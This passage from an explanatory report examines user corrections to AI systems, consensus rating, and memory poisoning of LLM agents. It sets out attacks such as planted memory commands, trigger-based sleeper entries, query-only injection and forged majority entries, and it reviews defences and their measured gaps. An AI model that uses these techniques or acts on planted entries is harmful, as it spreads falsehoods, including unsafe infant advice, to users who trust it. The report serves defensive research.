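For the first note, *r̄* is 0.6. This gives 0.41 with 20 ratings but 0.32 with 10 equally favourable ratings, which is too low.

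The main weakness of this idea for corrections is that people on both sides of a political divide can agree on something false. Some grandparents on both the left and the right believe that pasteurised honey is safe for babies. If enough of them rated the company's sentence, it could pass with an *f<sub>n</sub>* near zero. The method is better at catching claims that one side accepts because it likes them than mistakes that both sides share.

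### Accuracy and speed of Community Notes

Published notes seem fairly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about covid vaccines accurate, and other studies in which notes reduced reposting of misleading posts by 45–62%. But the total effect on misinformation was smaller, because many notes appeared too late or not at all.

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, and Meta, which uses a similar system, reported publishing about 6%. X's notes appear on average 26 hours after the original post. Historically, about 80% of the engagement with a post had already happened by the time a note appeared. This caution is partly deliberate, since *Birdwatch* says the system's designers cared more about avoiding bad notes than about publishing every good one.

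Many notes stop receiving ratings before they have enough to be published. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other main requirement but did not score high enough for helpfulness. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. An obscure correction to a question-answering system would probably attract even fewer volunteers than a note on a popular post.

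Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong on each of eight measures as those of at least five notes X has already published. The rule blocks the note if any note that X has rated unhelpful did at least as well on all eight. The note must also still qualify after one more strongly negative rating. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this would have added about 36,000 to the 92,000 that X published. When both systems published the same note, the new rule was typically 0.9 hours faster. Among raters X had chosen at random, 85.8% of ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for X's own selections.

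The original algorithm performed less well in simulations. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on simulated raters and notes whose true qualities were known. When every honest rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it missed more than 40% in every condition tested. When the notes were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

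That last figure is hard to square with the high accuracy of the vaccine notes. The simulations tested the core algorithm without all of X's additional checks, and "helpful" doesn't mean quite the same as "accurate". The simulations still suggest that the method needs many ratings from a suitable mix of people, which a correction memory may not have.

### Fake accounts and coordinated ratings

Anyone designing a system that counts users has to consider *Sybil attacks*, in which one person controls many accounts. Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes these attacks harder, but the attacker can give the accounts different fake viewpoints.

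Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, measured this risk in simulations with real rating data. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores would have passed the helpfulness threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. The researchers estimated that ten ratings would cost about $30, mostly to maintain the accounts. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. The study tested only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards or the reactions of genuine users, so an attack on the full system should be harder.

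Suppressing good notes may be easier than promoting bad ones. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm failed completely once about 12% of raters consistently marked helpful notes as unhelpful, even without coordinating. The system normally filters out raters who often disagree with the final decisions. But with that many bad raters, the decisions began to match their ratings, so the filter no longer caught them.

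Laprevotte's replay also showed a trade-off between suppression and promotion attacks. With the existing system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, and five accounts together could promote 4.0%. Adding the new rule lowered suppression to 5.6% but raised promotion to 17.7%. For a memory used to give advice on feeding babies, that increase in successful promotion would be a serious drawback to faster sharing.

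X has several defences against coordinated ratings. It looks for groups of accounts that rate in suspiciously similar ways, checks whether a note's score depends on the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires helpful ratings to outnumber unhelpful ones by at least four on each side of the viewpoint scale. Selvam and colleagues helped introduce another check, in which X asks some contributors to rate a note and doesn't publish it if its score among them differs too much from its overall score.

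This last defence is especially useful because attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if the system samples 1% of users for each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. A correction memory could sample users in the same way without copying the rest of the algorithm.

### How a private correction could become a shared one

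The parent's correction about honey should start in that parent's private memory, where the system can use it immediately while deciding whether to share it with other users. If that process fails at any point, the correction stays private and still benefits the family.

The system then needs to establish the correction's scope. It could propose "Applies to all children under one" and ask the parent to confirm. For the peanut correction, it could ask whether peanuts are unsafe for everyone or only for someone in the household. The answer helps separate facts from personal needs. A confident user may still overstate the scope, so the system should check it against a source.

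Sharing a correction with other users also needs permission. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) recommends getting consent before sharing a user's experience, and letting people inspect and delete what the system has learned from them. The system can keep the link to the parent in a restricted record and write a general sentence about honey for everyone else, without mentioning the parent or the baby.

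The next factor is whether other users independently dispute the same premise. In the earlier example, one dispute from an ordinary user raised the probability that a premise was false from 5% to 51%. If a second user disputes it independently, and the same rates apply, the odds rise from 20:19 to 400:19, a probability of about 95%. With the bad actors included, each dispute multiplies the odds by only 4, so it takes four independent disputes to reach 93%. If the four users all work for the baby-food company, or all read the same website, the later disputes add little or no evidence.

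The system should choose at random which users it asks to confirm a correction. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of all accounts. If the system shares a correction once any three users confirm it, the attacker needs only three accounts. If it asks five random users and requires three confirmations, the chance that the attacker controls at least three of them is about 1 in 100,000. The attacker could still submit many corrections, so the system should limit repeated attempts.

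Random users may know nothing about botulism, however, and asking five people who share a misconception won't help. For medical facts, the system should check official guidance and ask a qualified reviewer when the guidance is unclear. Random sampling is more useful for facts ordinary users can judge, such as whether a shop has closed. A system could also give more weight to users whose past corrections were reliable, though it would have to learn those weights from feedback.

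A team can use a simpler process because someone is usually responsible for its shared information. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes workspaces with owners, stewards who can edit, and viewers who cannot change the original. Edits remain drafts, separate from the published version. A hospital could keep a new definition of "last year" as a draft until the person in charge of its reports approves it.

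Before wider release, the designer can run the paired test from *No Attacker Needed* on a sample of other users' questions. The sample should include questions whose answers the entry should not change, such as whether a six-year-old can take honey for a cough. If the entry improves answers about babies but also changes the answer about the six-year-old, its scope or wording needs more work. The system could then release the entry to a small share of users first, to limit the harm from errors the test missed.

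The shared entry should stay reversible for as long as the system uses it. X permanently locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, which may suit social media posts but not feeding advice that could change years later. The system should keep the earlier version and a record of the evidence for the new one. With that record, if the parent deletes their correction, the system can keep the general warning because official guidance still supports it. If no support is left, the system can withdraw the warning for everyone.

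## Protecting stored corrections from planted falsehoods

Suppose the baby-food company wants an assistant to tell other parents that pasteurised honey is safe from birth. According to Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, an attacker like this has three tasks. They must get the system to write an entry, control the entry's content, and have the system retrieve the entry later and act on it. If the entry has the right content, the chance of success is

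$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the three factors had invented values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the attack would work 27% of the time. A published success rate may cover only one or two of these factors, so it can greatly overstate the overall risk. Lin and colleagues cite InjecMEM, an attack that succeeded in 76.6% of cases where the system retrieved the planted entry, but in 35.6% of all cases.

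The attacker may be a user of the system. Such an attacker can easily enter a falsehood and have it stored, because a correctable system invites users to type corrections and then saves them. Spreading the falsehood to other users is harder. If each user has a private memory, the falsehood affects only the attacker's own account, so keeping corrections private is the most effective defence against this kind of attacker.

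An attacker may also write a web page, email or document that the assistant reads on a user's behalf. This attacker needs no account and can plant falsehoods in a user's private memories, but has to get the assistant to save text from that material as a memory.

### Four ways an entry gets written

Dash and colleagues identify four routes into an assistant's memory. In the first, the assistant reads an instruction to remember something and saves it. TeachMe's correction button is a tidy version of this route. In the second, the assistant has a standing instruction to save anything useful and decides what qualifies. In the third, a conversation grows too long for the assistant to hold, so it saves a summary. In the fourth, it turns a task it has just completed into a reusable procedure.

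The first route is the easiest to guard, because a program can check whether the instruction came from the user. On the other three routes, the model decides what to keep. It receives the user's words, web pages and old memories as one stretch of text, and can't reliably tell where each part came from. If a parent asks for a summary of an article on weaning, the model may store a false sentence from the article as something the parent believes.

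Summaries cause a further problem because they can remove signs that something was wrong with the original. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, had one agent post hostile messages in a discussion and another model summarise the thread. The summaries contained no insults and passed a standard toxicity check, but agents that read them still wrote more hostile replies than agents that read summaries of a polite thread. Cleaning the messages before summarising them greatly reduced the effect, but cleaning only the finished summary could leave it in place. The experiment concerned tone, not facts, but a designer should probably check factual claims before summarising too, while the system still has a record of who made them.

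### Planted commands and planted facts

An attacker can plant a command telling the assistant to remember something, or plant only a false statement and rely on the assistant to save it without being told to. Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 tests that covers both. They ran it on two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each test, they hid an attack in material the assistant had to read, checked whether the planted content reached its memory, and then asked a related question in a new session.

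| What the attacker planted | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used later, if written | HERMES: written | HERMES: used later, if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that waits for a routine reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A repeated claim, for the summary to pick up | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
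| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The rate of writing averages about 50% across the two assistants but differs greatly between them. Multiplying each assistant's two rates for false facts gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES, with the same model in both. HERMES saves information much more freely and places its saved memory in the model's input at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model searches for them. Memory design therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

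These figures could be too low for some real deployments. The tests involving email, web browsing and Slack labelled the attacker's text as untrusted, which an ordinary assistant may not do. More importantly for user correction, MPBench leaves out memories shared by several people and attackers who act as users, both of which are present in a correctable system that serves many people.

The difference between commands and facts matters most for filters. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to catch *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of the attacks that left obvious traces, such as commands and heavy repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs, while two others flagged 45% and 53%, too many for practical use.

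Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks lowered its overall detection rate from 67.7% to 61.6%. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, made its detection rates for the two kinds of attack nearly equal, but it still caught fewer than half of either.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found an even larger gap in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injection in emails meant to poison an assistant's memory. It flagged 85% of the emails that contained orders and 6% of those that contained polite requests or false claims. This kind of filter checks for attempts to control the assistant. "Pasteurised honey is safe from birth" contains no such attempt, so only a fact-check could catch it.

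### When the attacker is an ordinary user

The best-known test of the case that MPBench leaves out is MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker could only ask questions and read the replies, like any other user, but all users shared one memory, where the agent stored its past reasoning as examples for later questions. The attacker's questions led the agent to write misleading examples itself. In one test, these examples caused the agent to look up the wrong patient's records when another user asked about a particular patient.

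On average, the attack got its entries stored 98.2% of the time and changed later answers 76.8% of the time. The second rate ranged from 57.0% for confusing two patients in the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for steering an online shopper to a different product.

The test closest to ordinary question answering used multiple-choice exam questions. The attacker tried to make the agent pick a wrong option whenever a chosen term appeared, and succeeded 68.9% of the time. Accuracy on unrelated exam questions also fell by 10 percentage points, apparently because the planted examples crowded out useful ones. On the other tasks, performance on unrelated questions hardly changed, so other users would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

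The attacker had a large advantage in these tests, however. In the hospital and shopping tests, other users contributed only 50 questions, while the attacker submitted 15, each in several versions. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of honest questions for some of the attacks:

| Task | Success with 25 honest questions | Success with 100 honest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two patients (MIMIC-III) | 68.9% | 31.1% |
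| Swapping a medication (eICU) | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| Swapping a product (Webshop) | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Additional honest use helped a lot in one case, MIMIC-III, and very little in the other two. The researchers suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so honest entries compete with the planted ones when the system searches its memory. If this is right, protection depends less on the size of the memory than on how many honest entries resemble the victim's question. Thousands of parents may have asked about honey, but perhaps nobody has asked about a rare metabolic disorder, so a single planted entry about the disorder would have no competition.

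*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that MINJA assumes the system stores whole exchanges. Many newer systems pick out the important facts, rewrite them and discard the rest, and the paper argues that earlier attacks fail against these systems. It also presents an attack designed to survive the rewriting, which succeeded up to 95% of the time. This attack works only when a particular phrase appears in the later question, so most users would never trigger it.

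Torres and colleagues also found that rewriting gave only slight protection. They sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to assistants built on five memory systems. The planted content reached memory about 98% of the time on average, and the only two systems below 100% transform the text before saving it. The planted entry changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time, averaged over all the systems and four models.

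A memory system that selects what to keep would probably stop some of MINJA's entries. But a correction button marks the user's sentence as important, so the selection step will usually keep it.

### Entries that wait for the right question

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied *sleeper memory poisoning*, in which a document makes the assistant save a false memory about its user that has no effect until a related subject comes up. In one example, a marketing page makes the assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The study tested separately whether models from the first half of 2026 saved, retrieved and used such memories.

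The table shows the results for memories meant to change the conversation, such as false preferences or beliefs. The assistants wrote their own memories, and the later question was related to the planted memory.

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
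| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 covers only writing. Multiplying its three rates gives an overall success rate of about 50%. The researchers' own end-to-end figures for the six models range from 41.0% to 73.9%. When the later question was unrelated to the planted memory, the assistants rarely retrieved it, and the attack worked at most 1% of the time.

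The models' ranking also changes from stage to stage. GPT-5.4 saved almost everything but used it least often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to plant a memory in, but it relied on more of what it retrieved than either GPT model did. A safety test that covers only writing to memory could therefore favour the wrong model.

The setup around the model also greatly affected how often planted memories were saved. When a separate program decided what to save, the rate fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Memories meant to change the assistant's actions, such as where it sends files, were harder to plant in every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of them.

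The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the companies' public websites. They planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, these results show that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how common it is.

Others had found the same weakness in commercial products. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could make Google's Gemini save false facts about him, including that he was 102 years old. In 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported that companies were using links on their websites to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources. These companies had a commercial motive, much like the invented baby-food company. Dash and colleagues cite both reports.

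A planted entry can remain effective in later sessions. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in an assistant's memory file and then started five new sessions, each with a related request. With GPT-5.4, 8.3% of the attacks worked in the first session and 8.3% in the fifth. The other four models showed no steady decline either. This is to be expected, since the model received the same unchanged file each time.

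### Guarding the way in

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be careful about what it saves. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to improve such a warning over many rounds of attacks. With the final version, GPT-5.5 saved 1.2% of false preferences and beliefs, down from 99.8%, and Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2%, down from 95.0%. The models still saved things when users directly asked them to.

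The researchers then let the attacker adapt by searching again for a good attack, this time against the defended assistant. The rate rose again, to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi K2.6, but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For some models, then, a warning that stops an old attack almost completely can still fail against a new one.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a general warning about stored information cut the share of attacks that planted something in Claude Sonnet 4.6's memory from 22.2% to zero, but it also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks from 87.9% to 78.6%. With the open model Qwen3-235B, the share of successful attacks rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. There were only 36 attacks of this type, so the increase may be due to chance, but the warning clearly didn't help that model.

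The assistant could also ask the user before saving anything. This should help when the attack comes from a web page, because a parent who has never mentioned pasteurised honey might wonder why the assistant is asking to save a claim about it. But the question has to show the exact sentence to be saved and its source. One of the most successful attacks in MPBench planted a command that took effect when the user gave a routine reply, so a vague "Shall I go on?" could prompt the reply that triggers the attack.

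There seems to be little direct evidence on how many planted entries people would catch this way. In the earlier experiment by Park and colleagues, people missed about a third of invented details even when asked to look for errors. Someone who sees the same confirmation box ten times a day will probably do worse. Confirmation also does nothing against an attacker who is a user, since they will click "yes".

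A system can also score each candidate entry before storing it. Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, which has three versions of increasing strictness. In the middle version, a model rates the entry's type *t* and origin *o* from 0 to 1, and an ordinary program calculates its risk:

$$\text{risk} = t \times (1 - o)$$

The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for a statement by the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The program rejects any entry that has a risk of 0.6 or more or doesn't seem useful enough.

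An instruction in an untrusted email has a risk of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the program rejects it. But a factual claim in the same email has a risk of zero, and so does anything the user types. This rule would therefore let in the sentence about pasteurised honey whether it came from the email or the user. Even in the attacks the rule was designed to stop, at least 70% of the planted entries got through with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

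The strictest version uses seven checks and a second model that looks for signs that an attacker manipulated the first. With the three more capable models in the study, it admitted an average of 15% of planted entries. Adding a check at retrieval brought the attacks' overall success rate below 12%, and the assistants lost little of their ability to answer questions about a simulated work week. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, the strictest version admitted 77% of planted entries, though the retrieval check brought the overall success rate down to 20%. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the defence.

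This result is encouraging for assistants that read email, but the strict version would need major changes to handle user corrections. Its most important check gives a low score to any entry that could change the assistant's behaviour, and every correction is meant to do that. If the judging model applied this check literally, it would reject the parent's warning about botulism along with the company's sentence. If it applied the check loosely, the company's sentence would score well on the other checks, because the user is the most trusted source and a contradiction with existing memories lowers the total score by at most a tenth.

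### Labelling the source and limiting its influence

Provenance could help with entries that get past these checks, but only if something in the system acts on it. Xu and colleagues marked an assistant's whole memory as untrusted before showing it to the model. Fewer attacks succeeded, but almost entirely because the models saved fewer planted entries. Once a planted entry was in memory, the label rarely stopped a model from acting on it. Across three models and two types of attack, the label appeared to help at this stage in only one of the six combinations, and that difference was within the variation between repeated runs.

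One reason may be that the label covered everything. If a parent's allergy notes and a stranger's claims are both labeled "untrusted", the model can't use the label to choose between them. Labeling each entry separately would be more informative, but the model could still ignore the labels.

A program can enforce the label by limiting which answers or actions a low-trust entry can affect. For this to work, the system must also track trust through summaries. A simple rule is to give a derived entry the trust level of its least trusted source:

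$$\text{trust}(\text{summary}) = \min_i \; \text{trust}(\text{source}_i)$$

Suppose official feeding guidance has a trust level of 3 and an unverified user statement has a level of 1. A summary that combines the two gets a 1, so the company can't make its sentence look official by having the system summarise it alongside the guidance. Lin and colleagues describe a more elaborate system by Louck, TMA-NM, which ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin, so that summarising the entry or having a trusted tool repeat it can't raise its authority. Louck checked the rule in a formal model and showed that the logic works if the system labels every origin correctly.

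The simple rule also downgrades good information, since a page of sound advice drops to level 1 if a single unverified remark goes into the summary. Lin and colleagues also cite Karunanidhi, who found that plain false statements got past content filters. Penalising untrusted sources more heavily could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude true evidence from those sources, such as the parent's correction.

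Any text in a model's input may influence its answer, so a program can't enforce a limit on an entry's influence just by telling the model to give it less weight. One solution is to answer the question twice, with and without the low-trust entry. If the entry changes an answer about a baby's safety from "no" to "yes", the system keeps the "no" and mentions the disputed claim separately. If it changes a restaurant suggestion, the system can accept the new answer. This doubles the computation for some questions, and the designer must still decide which subjects need the stricter treatment. It can also preserve the model's own errors, since the low-trust entry may be a true correction.

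The system can ask the user to confirm an action just before taking it. GLM-5, one of the models in the study by Xu and colleagues, did this without a special defence. When a remembered note contained an instruction to send data to an unfamiliar address, it asked for confirmation and skipped the step if none came. It saved 25.0% of the planted notes but acted on only 11.1% in each later session. The researchers say that asking for confirmation also lowered its score on ordinary tasks, where nobody was there to confirm legitimate requests.

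### Comparing entries with each other

An entry that looks fine by itself may stand out among others on the same subject. In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a defence on this idea, partly because an earlier study found that model-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries when examining them one at a time.

A-MemGuard retrieves several memories for a question and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of the main entities and the relations between them, then measures how far each chain is from the others. If the distance is above a set threshold, A-MemGuard leaves that memory out. It also saves the rejected chain as a "lesson", and the agent has to reconsider if it later plans something similar.

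In the honey example, the system might retrieve five entries. Four imply that babies shouldn't have honey, and the company's implies that pasteurised honey is fine. A-MemGuard would drop the company's entry and answer from the other four.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut the success rate of attacks by over 95%, and by over 97% on an agent that works with hospital records. Against indirect attacks, in which the attacker gets the agent to write the bad entries itself, the reduction was more than 60%. MINJA is an indirect attack, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide for a system whose users can add to a shared memory. A-MemGuard also kept higher accuracy on ordinary tasks than the other defences tested.

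The method assumes that most entries in memory are genuine. But it compares only the entries that the system retrieves, and an attacker can plant several entries about one question. If three of the five entries about honey come from the company, the system will drop the two true ones, even if the memory holds a million genuine entries on other subjects.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker adds forged entries to the memory until they form the majority, and makes them agree with each other. According to the paper, A-MemGuard works against attacks that add only a few entries but fails against this one. The paper's defence, SENTINEL, relies on labels for each entry's origin and tracks where untrusted information spreads, so agreement between entries doesn't help the attacker.

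Majority comparison can also reject good corrections, because a good correction often disagrees at first with most of the entries in memory. Suppose a memory holds four statements that natural foods are safe for babies, and a parent adds the first report of the danger of botulism. The new entry leads to a different conclusion, so the defence may drop it and even save it as a mistake to avoid. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, where such cases may be rare, but a correction memory exists mainly to handle them. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit memories of plain facts, because plain facts don't come with chains of reasoning to compare.

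It would be safer to look for outside evidence when the comparison shows disagreement. The official guidance on honey would then settle the matter, whichever side had more entries. This takes longer than discarding the minority, but it is only necessary when entries conflict.

Information about how the entries arrived can also reveal an attack. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated entries can be detected from their metadata, even when an attacker controls several user accounts, and that existing defences examine only content. For example, 40 accounts might be created on the same day and all submit the same claim about honey. An attacker who knows about such a check can still evade it by using older accounts and spreading the entries over months, though this takes time and money. The check could also flag honest users, since a news story about infant botulism would lead many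 parents to make the same correction on the same day.

### Letting entries expire

If a planted entry doesn't fade by itself, the system can give it an expiration date. If ten parents a day ask a question that retrieves the company's sentence, a 30-day limit caps the number of affected answers at 300. Without a limit, the entry could keep affecting answers for years.

This limits the damage from an unnoticed attack but doesn't prevent one. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker who can use the system at any time can add an entry just before the victim asks a question. The attacker can also add it again each month. Some systems extend the life of entries that they use often, and Lin and colleagues warn that this rule may preserve planted entries while legitimate ones lapse. For example, each time a parent asked about honey, the system would extend the life of a false claim about it.

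True entries expire as well. The danger of botulism won't change in 30 days, so a short limit would remove a good correction and bring back the old answer. A designer could set the limit by subject, such as a few weeks for a shop's opening hours and much longer for medical facts. Attackers would then have the most reason to plant long-lived entries, so those need the strictest check before they are stored. When an entry reaches its limit, the system could look for supporting evidence again before removing it.

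Some evidence suggests that clearing out old entries also helps when nobody is attacking. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, describes a system that scores an agent's stored experiences, gives risky ones less weight, and retires those that are out of date or in conflict. In tests without attackers, it completed 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points more web tasks than the best earlier memory system in the comparison, and gained 2.4 to 3.5 points on programming and command-line tasks. These gains come from the whole system, so the share due to retiring entries is unclear. Still, they suggest that a designer can remove entries regularly without making the system less useful, as long as the system can judge well which ones to remove.

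### Finding and undoing an attack

Some planted entries will get through, so the system also needs a way to find and remove them. The model is apparently not good at doing this itself. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the assistants had explicit permission at the start of each session to inspect their memory, edit it and challenge anything suspicious. Across three models and five later sessions, they didn't change or delete any entries.

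A separate audit seems more promising. It could start with the entries that matter most, such as those that changed many answers or affected health advice. This requires the system to log which entries it retrieved for each answer. The log also lets the operator find and notify people who received a wrong answer.

Once an auditor finds a planted entry, the simplest remedy is to restore an earlier copy of the memory. Suppose the company adds its sentence on Monday morning, an auditor finds it on Friday morning, and honest users add 200 corrections a day in between. Restoring Sunday's copy removes the sentence, anything the system derived from it, and about 800 honest corrections. It may also bring back entries that users deleted during the week. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that a rollback should apply current deletions and access rules to the old copy.

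If the system recorded what each entry depends on, it can instead delete only the bad entry and anything derived from it, and keep the 800 corrections. But how much good information it loses still depends on how it built its summaries.

Lin and colleagues tested this in LinEra, a system that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. They deleted 1% of the messages in a set of long conversations. When LinEra had summarised whole sessions, the deletion made 73.0% of the summaries and other derived memories unreadable, and LinEra's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four messages at a time, the deletion made only 3.8% unreadable, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

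A system likely to be attacked should therefore keep its summaries small. In this test, smaller summaries also gave more accurate answers before any deletion, though they probably take more storage and computation. The system can also rebuild a lost summary from the remaining messages if it has kept them.

An attacker can make cleanup more destructive by spreading false entries across many conversations, so that removing them all destroys many summaries. The attacker can also resubmit the same sentence after the cleanup. The operator can keep a record of rejected claims and the evidence against them, which makes repeated claims quicker to check. But the operator shouldn't use the record to block claims automatically, because the auditor may have been wrong, and an attacker could get a true correction banned by submitting it from suspicious-looking accounts.

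## Retraining the model on feedback from many users

A stored sentence about honey helps only when someone asks a question that retrieves it. Developers who retrain a model on users' feedback usually want a broader improvement, such as fewer irrelevant answers on every subject. Retraining can also use feedback from the many users who just press a thumbs-down button. These ratings give a correction memory no sentence to store, but a hundred thousand of them can teach a model a good deal about what people dislike.

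Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *BlenderBot 3* that paying people to write training examples, instead of using feedback from users, doesn't scale well and may not reflect what real users are interested in. Meta put the BlenderBot 3 chatbot on a public website in August 2022, partly to collect feedback from the adults in the United States who used it. The researchers planned to retrain it in large batches, not after each conversation, which gives a developer time to inspect the feedback first.

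### How a rating reaches the weights

Developers often begin by training a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how people would rate a reply. They need it because users rate few replies. BlenderBot 3's users rated only about 4.5% of its messages, and a reward model can estimate ratings for the rest. Developers then train the main model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They can repeat the process by using the reward model to rate the improved model's new replies.

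A single bad rating has little direct effect, but it can slightly change how the reward model scores thousands of other replies. Some training methods skip the reward model and learn from the ratings directly.

### What retraining has gained

In *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2022) collected FeedbackQA, a dataset of 9,434 pieces of feedback on a system that answered questions about Covid-19. For each question, the system chose a passage from a health agency or government website. Crowdworkers rated the passages on a four-point scale from "bad" to "excellent" and explained their ratings.

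They used the ratings to train a *reranker*, a second model that rescored the system's five best passages. The final score was a sum:

$$S(A) = P(A \text{ is the right passage}) + P(\text{people would rate } A \text{ excellent})$$

Suppose the original system scores two passages 0.50 and 0.40, and the reranker scores them 0.30 and 0.60. The second passage ranks higher, with a total of 1.00 against 0.80.

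Li and colleagues also trained a reranker on the system's original training data, to find out how much a second model would help without any feedback. They tested each version on the system that had received the feedback and on a stronger one that hadn't:

| Reranker | Accuracy of the original system | Accuracy of the stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.75% | 67.42% |
| Trained on the original data | 65.98% | 68.33% |
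| Trained on feedback | 66.59% | 69.12% |
| Trained on both | 67.97% | 70.10% |

The feedback reranker improved the original system by 1.8 percentage points, but the reranker without feedback provided about two-thirds of that gain. The feedback reranker's advantage over the one without feedback was statistically significant only on the stronger system. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.7% on questions about the Canadian pages, even though nobody had given feedback on those pages. It fell from 81.2% to 77.1% on questions about the World Health Organization's pages.

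Li and colleagues also used the written explanations to train a model to explain why an answer was good or bad. They then asked people to judge 60 answers. People judged 81.7% correctly with the model's explanations and 69.2% without any. However, the original feedback came from crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and the researchers acknowledge that real users' feedback could be noisy or hostile.

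Shuster and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback, also from crowdworkers. The table shows the results for SeeKeR, an earlier chatbot that searched the internet before replying:

| Feedback used in training | Replies judged good |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Comments in free text | 51.3% |
| Better replies written by users | 52.2% |
| Good or bad ratings, with the best method | 55.5% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 56.7% |
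| Corrections to the step that failed, plus ratings | 59.1% |

A correction to a failed step might supply a better search query or point out the passage the chatbot should have used. Such corrections helped more than a better final reply did. The difference was smaller on a second chatbot (42.0% compared with 40.3%), but combining step corrections with ratings again worked best.

### Learning from the public

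In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) retrained BlenderBot 3 with feedback from its public website. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new version's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. The website's users also liked more of the new version's messages (3.47%, up from 2.12%) and disliked slightly fewer (1.40%, down from 1.63%).

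Much of the chatbot's improvement may have come from paid annotations rather than the public's ratings. In tests with a smaller model, training directly on the public's ratings brought no significant gain, so the researchers used a reward model. When trained on 94,428 public ratings, the reward model predicted crowdworkers' judgments with 80.7% accuracy. A reward model trained on 22,928 annotations by paid crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and adding a filtered set of public ratings raised this only to 89.2%.

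A thumbs-down is hard to interpret. Crowdworkers approved of 53.2% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical and 45.8% of those marked as inappropriate. A thumbs-up was more reliable but added little information, since crowdworkers approved of 89.7% of the replies that users had liked and 82.5% of those that nobody had rated.

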